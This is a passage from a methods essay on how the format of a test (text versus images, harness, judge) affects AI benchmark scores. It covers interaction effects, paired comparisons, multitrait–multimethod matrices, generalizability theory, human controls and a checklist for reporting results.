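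The format effect is the largest of the three, but it can't change the ranking, because it raises or lowers both models' scores equally. Without the interaction, model B would lead by 2.5 points in both formats. The interaction shifts the gap by 12.5 points, towards model A on text and towards model B on images, so A leads by 10 points on text and B leads by 15 on images. With two models and two formats, the ranking reverses whenever the interaction is larger in absolute value than the model effect.

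Model B's lead in the overall average depends on giving the formats equal weight. For someone whose work is more than 60% text, model A would be the better choice.

Squaring the effects shows that the model accounts for 1.3% of the variation, the format for 65.3% and the interaction for 33.3%. *SafetyRepro* (2026) calculates similar shares for tests of AI safety and divides the share due to implementation choices, such as the prompt template, by the share due to the model. In the example above, that ratio would be 49. A high ratio is a reason not to compare scores from different set-ups, but only the interaction can show whether the ranking would change.

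*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) divided the variation in safety scores among models, benchmarks and *scaffolds*, another name for harnesses. The average effect of the scaffold was negligible. The interaction between scaffold and benchmark was about 3.2 times as large but accounted for only 1.5% of the variation. Effects can still be large in particular cases. Changing the scaffold moved a DeepSeek model's score on TruthfulQA by as much as 47.5 points.

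The same approach works for a single question. Zhang and colleagues, who tested models with and without the image and the question, model a correct answer as

log-odds of a correct answer = base + *v* × (visual term) + *t* × (text term) + *vt* × (joint term),

where *v* is 1 if the model receives the image and 0 if it doesn't, and *t* does the same for the question. Each term depends on both the item and the model's ability. The joint term is an interaction, because it counts only when the model has both sources.

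Some studies test the same models in several formats but use different items in each format. *CogGym* (2026) measured how well models predict people's answers in psychology experiments. For 15 groups of models, the share of variation in people's answers that the models explained was 0.13 lower for image experiments than for text ones, and lower still for video. But the experiments differed between formats, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the task. *CogGym* notes that the video experiments are longer and require tracking moving objects.

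### Comparing answers question by question

Since each model answers the same questions in both formats, a researcher should compare the answers in pairs. Let *b* be the number of questions a model gets right only as text, *c* the number it gets right only as images, and *n* the total. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*.

Suppose model A answered 100 questions in both formats. If every question it got right as an image was also right as text, then *b* (questions right only as text) is 30, *c* (questions right only as an image) is 0, and the standard error of the difference between the two scores is 4.6 points. If only 30 questions were right in both formats, *b* is 50, *c* is 20 and the standard error is 7.8 points. Treating the two scores as coming from different questions would give 6.4 points in both cases.

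*McNemar's test* uses only *b* and *c*. If the format makes no difference, a question the model gets right in only one format is equally likely to be right in either. When Lee and colleagues translated their Korean questions into English, Gemini 3 Flash got 38 right only in Korean and two only in English. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about once in 670 million experiments.

To show that the format matters more for one model than for another, a researcher has to test the interaction, which is the difference between the two models' format gaps. Finding that one gap is statistically significant and the other is not isn't enough. If model A's gap is 30 points and model B's is 5, the interaction is 25 points. The researcher estimates it by calculating the difference for every question and averaging the results. If the differences for individual questions have a standard deviation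 of 80 points, 100 questions give a standard error of 8, and the interaction is clear. With 25 questions the standard error is 16, and chance could explain the result.

Missing answers can bias a paired comparison. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five models on 4,751 questions with and without the image. GPT-5.5 gave usable answers in both conditions for only 805 questions, which the researchers warn is a small and non-random subset. These may be the easier questions. A second analysis that counts every missing answer as wrong would show how much the missing answers affect the result.

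### The multitrait–multimethod matrix

A gap between scores in two formats doesn't show whether either score reflects the intended ability. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check this. A researcher measures at least two abilities ("traits") in at least two formats ("methods") and calculates the correlation between each pair of scores. For AI, the correlations are usually calculated across models, so a high one means that models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other. The correlations form a *multitrait–multimethod matrix*, shown here with invented numbers.

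| | Rules, text | Rules, images | Arithmetic, text | Arithmetic, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, text | 0.90 | | | |
| Rules, images | **0.70** | 0.88 | | |
| Arithmetic, text | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.92 | |
| Arithmetic, images | 0.22 | 0.45 | **0.68** | 0.90 |

The diagonal shows each test's reliability, its correlation with a repeat of itself, and should have the highest values. The bold values are correlations between tests of the same ability in different formats. They should be well above zero, which is *convergent* evidence that both versions measure the same thing. They should also be higher than the correlations between different abilities, even those tested in the same format (0.40 and 0.45), which is *discriminant* evidence. If the 0.70 and the 0.40 changed places, a model's score on the text puzzles would be a better predictor of its arithmetic in text than of its performance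 on the same puzzles as pictures.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this method to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they predicted the correlation between each pair from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a score format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that software checks for an exact match, and free answers that another model judges. A shared format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for a shared concept. When they separated only model-judged benchmarks from the rest, the format coefficient rose to 0.526, and a shared concept no longer predicted a higher correlation.

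Benchmarks of social bias showed a similar pattern. Models' rankings on one benchmark's gender questions were closer to their rankings on its race questions than to their rankings on another benchmark's gender questions. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ's questions describe ambiguous situations in which the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model can answer incorrectly because it reasons poorly or because it is biased.

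These results are a reason to distrust benchmark labels, but weaker evidence about format than a true matrix would be. Nobody had written the same questions in all three score formats, so benchmarks that share a format may also be alike in other ways. Desai and colleagues also didn't control for general ability, which can make strong models rank high on every capability test.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) came closer to the original method. It used several methods to measure six personality traits in models that play users with assigned personalities. In 99% of 360 tests, two measures of the same trait had a correlation significantly above zero. Only 71% of the tests showed a higher correlation between these measures than between different traits measured in the same way, and 68% met all the criteria. A researcher who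 checked only whether the methods agreed would have passed nearly all the tests. The correlations were calculated across 75 personas rather than across models, so the study did not need many models.

Factor analysis can express the same idea in an equation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from

*x* = *Lf* + *e*,

where *x* is a list of benchmark scores, *f* contains the underlying abilities, *L* says how strongly each score depends on each ability, and *e* is what remains. If a researcher adds a factor for each format to *f*, *L* would show how much a score depends on the format. Estimating those extra numbers takes tests that cross abilities with formats, and many models.

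### Generalizability theory

*Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates how well a score would hold up under other items, formats or graders. It treats each score as a sum of effects, as in the worked example, and estimates the variance of each effect. When the aim is to rank models, variance matters only if it involves the model. A hard item lowers everyone's score, but an item that is hard only for model A changes the ranking. The error variance in a comparison of models is

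*E* = *V*(model × item) / *I* + *V*(model × format) / *F* + *V*(rest) / (*IF*),

where *I* is the number of items and *F* the number of formats. The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of the variance in average scores that comes from lasting differences between models:

*G* = *V*(model) / (*V*(model) + *E*).

Suppose the variances, in squared percentage points, are 100 for models, 600 for model × item, 50 for model × format and 900 for the rest.

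| Formats | Items | Error variance | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 65.0 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 51.5 | 0.66 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 50.0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 100 | 25.7 | 0.80 |

With one format, *G* can't exceed 0.67 however many items are added, because more items don't reduce the model × format variance. Adding two formats raises *G* more than adding 900 items does.

This calculation assumes that the claim covers many formats and that the test samples some of them. If the claim is only that models can infer rules *from pictures*, a model's strength or weakness with pictures is part of what the test should measure. The 50 then counts toward the true differences instead of the error, and 100 items in one format give a *G* of 150 / 165, or 0.91. The same scores can therefore be good evidence for a claim about pictures but poor evidence for a claim about many formats.

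In the example with models A and B, the estimated variance between models is −75, and analysts treat negative estimates as zero. The data show no difference between A and B that would carry over to other formats, but two models and two formats are far too few for a useful estimate.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applied the theory to benchmarks where AI judges score free answers. Across 350,000 judgments, the judge limited reliability just as the format does in the table. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, *G* could not exceed 0.60 with a single judge using a 0–5 scale, however many questions the systems answered. This limit assumes the judge is drawn at random from a panel of nine, including a deliberately weak one. With a panel of six current models, the limit was 0.798.

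The form of the judgment mattered even more. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of giving points, the limit rose to 0.986 in a test of 11 systems. But this format introduced a bias, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) used a fully crossed design, in which each of several models rated every patient with every prompt template and format. With only one observation per combination, the study could not separate the highest-order interaction from random error. Repeating each combination would have made this possible.

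Repeated runs don't replace testing in another format. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), differences between runs accounted for only 0.6% to 1.2% of the variance, much less than differences between items or interactions between systems and items. A score can therefore be almost identical on every run and still depend heavily on the format. Each repeat also has to produce a new response. Anand found that the service delivering the questions had initially returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

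*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) permits averaging over versions of a prompt only if they all measure the same construct, with the same task, content, answer format and scoring. A picture and a description that lists its objects would not meet this condition if the construct includes finding the objects, so their scores should then be reported separately.

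### Checking that a translation keeps the information

All these methods assume that a puzzle remains the same puzzle in a new format. One check is whether a solver can work from the translation alone. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) had four models describe images without knowing the question, then answer it from their own descriptions. Average accuracy was only 0.1 to 3.4 points lower than with the images. The descriptions evidently kept most of what the models could use, but a model would lack any detail it never noticed in both conditions. Someone who sees the image well has to write or check the description to establish whether it is complete.

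In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (2021), one person studied the example grids of an ARC puzzle and wrote instructions, and another person, who saw the instructions but not the examples, tried to produce the answer for a new grid. For 354 of the 400 puzzles, at least one set of instructions worked. This shows that people can solve most ARC puzzles from written instructions. But the instructions state the rule, so they would be useless for testing whether a model can discover it.

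Translating a test into another format may make it easier or harder even when no information is lost. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) compared text and images that carried the same information by construction. Models did better with text in 19 of 20 comparisons. On problems about the maximum flow through a network, the median advantage for text was 31.6 points.

Removing part of the interface can also lower scores for reasons unrelated to the information it contained. *CogArena* (2026) gave agents psychology experiments on web pages and removed the screenshots to see whether the agents had used them. Scores fell by 43% on a picture-recognition task, but they also fell by 49% on a task about spotting fraudulent messages, even though all of that task's content was in the remaining text. Without the second task, the researchers could have taken the whole 43% drop as evidence that the agents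 used the images. A control task whose content is unaffected by the change shows how much the change disrupts the agent in other ways.

### Giving people the same version

If a new format makes a test easier, it should be easier for people too. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the shapes in Raven's matrices, picture puzzles much like Mensa's, with digits:

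```
[2] [3] [4]
[3] [4] [5]
[4] [5] [ ]
```

The digits rise by one along each row and column, so the answer is 6. Forty students attempted grids like this, and their error rates were close to those of 80 other people who attempted the original picture puzzles, so the digits don't seem to have made the puzzles much easier for people. The comparison is approximate because the two groups may have differed in ability and the individual puzzles differed. GPT-3 outscored the students on average, which is evidence that it could infer rules, though Webb and colleagues point out that the digit puzzles don't test reasoning from pictures.

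Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave similar grids to 301 people and two later GPT models. In one version, the blank could be anywhere in the grid instead of always at the lower right.

| | Blank at lower right | Blank in a random position |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% |

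The models beat people in one version and lost by almost 30 points in the other, a reversal like the one in the example with models A and B. Without the human scores, someone could have argued that moving the blank makes the puzzles harder. GPT-4 also named the blank's position correctly in all nine possible places, so it had apparently understood the layout. But when the blank is at the end, a model that writes from left to right can answer by continuing the sequence. Its failure with the blank elsewhere counts as weak reasoning if the construct includes using a rule in any direction, and as an interface problem if it doesn't. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones may not have this weakness.

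*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) tested people and models on spatial tasks presented both as pictures and as grids of characters. The last column shows the model's gain from text minus people's gain. This is the differential-boost calculation, with the model as the group that may need the change in format.

| Task | People, images | People, text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, images | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text | Difference in gains |
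|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right map after a tour | 100.0% | 66.7% | 30.0% | 51.7% | 55.0 |
| Add two grids of dots | 98.0% | 98.0% | 48.0% | 91.5% | 43.5 |
| Imagine another viewpoint | 80.0% | 75.0% | 21.8% | 50.0% | 33.2 |
| Judge the angle between lines | 82.0% | 98.0% | 40.5% | 70.5% | 14.0 |
| Recognise a rotated shape | 78.5% | 90.0% | 29.9% | 37.5% | −3.9 |

Claude scored 7.6 points higher on the rotation task with text, but people gained 11.5 points. The text version used flat shapes instead of three-dimensional ones, which made it easier. On the map task, text made the problem much harder for people and easier for Claude. A text-only map test would have shown people leading by 15 points instead of 70. The comparison is limited on the dot task, because people already score 98% and have almost no room to gain.

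A statistical test of such differences should include an interaction term. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) fitted a regression predicting accuracy from the version of a riddle (genuine or look-alike), the solver (person or model), and the interaction between the two. People solved 36.7% of genuine riddles and 77.4% of look-alikes, while models were nearly perfect on the genuine ones and did worse on the look-alikes, a contrast that averaging the two versions would have hidden.

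Human controls are just as useful when a researcher removes information. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues changed how a simple game looked but kept its structure. 120 people played each version.

| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 1.8 minutes |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
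| Objects drawn as plain blocks and hidden among decoy blocks of different colours | 7.7 minutes |
| All of these visual cues removed | 20 minutes |

Many players gave up on the last version, so the true effect may be larger. In a smaller game that a learning program could finish, hiding the cues doubled people's playing time, but the program needed about four million actions with or without them. Part of people's advantage over such programs therefore came from recognising things like ladders and keys. People looking at a picture probably have a similar advantage over a model reading rows of numbers.

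The rest of the test also has to match for people and models. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes a grammar study in which people outperformed language models, but only the people had received extra context. It recommends matching instructions, examples and motivation.

### Few models and many possible interfaces

Estimating a matrix of correlations precisely requires many models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) built one from 25. With 25 models, an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.75, too wide to show that it is higher than a correlation of 0.30. With 53 models, the interval would still run from 0.27 to 0.68.

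These intervals assume that the models are independent, but models from one company often share training data and methods, and so make similar mistakes. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families of models when calculating uncertainty. AI judges are not fully independent either. Anand found that judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, so five judges from one company provide fewer than five independent opinions. Agreement between formats can also be misleading. Caban warns that raters who all see a distorted signal may agree on the distortion. Similarly, a model that has memorised a puzzle's answer may give that answer in every format.

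Researchers also tend to choose formats that are easy to produce, and "text" or "images" can each refer to very different formats. *TopoBench* (2026) gave models the same puzzles as plain-text drawings and as lists of numbers. Switching from drawings to lists changed accuracy by between −36.7 and +38.7 points, depending on the model and the puzzle. A study comparing text with images could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which text format it used.

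Someone who is free to choose the interface can easily get a desired score. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% with each of ten interfaces, and a test of 250 questions measures it with a standard error of about 3 points. The best of the ten results will average about 64.6% by chance alone, and a critic who reports the worst will get about 55.4%. When the interfaces really do differ, the range can be much wider. Claude Opus 5's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 40.68 to 100 when Han and colleagues changed the harness.

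Searching for a good interface is legitimate when the aim is to find out what a model can do, but the researcher should choose the interface using one set of questions and report the score on another. When the aim is to compare models, the researcher should do the same amount of searching for each model and for the human version of the test.

### A checklist for reporting a result

Many papers leave out the information that readers need to judge a score. Anand examined 628 and found that fewer than a quarter stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once. A report on a test in which the format might matter should:

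1. State the claim, and say which parts of the interface belong to the ability and which are only a means of access.
2. Describe the interface in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it, including the text encoding or image size, the form of the answer, the harness, the model version, and any tools and limits.
3. Give each model's score in each format, as ARC Prize does for its two harnesses, along with the chance level and, for visual tests, the no-image baseline.
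4. Count the questions that each model got right in both formats, in only one and in neither, and say what happened to missing answers.
5. Give the uncertainty of the difference between formats, and of any claim that this difference is larger for one model than for another.
6. Explain who or what translated the task, what they could see, and how the researchers checked that the translation kept the information without giving away the answer.
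7. Report how people did on the same version, or say that nobody has tested them on it.
8. List every interface the researchers tried, including those they abandoned, and say how they chose the one behind the main result.
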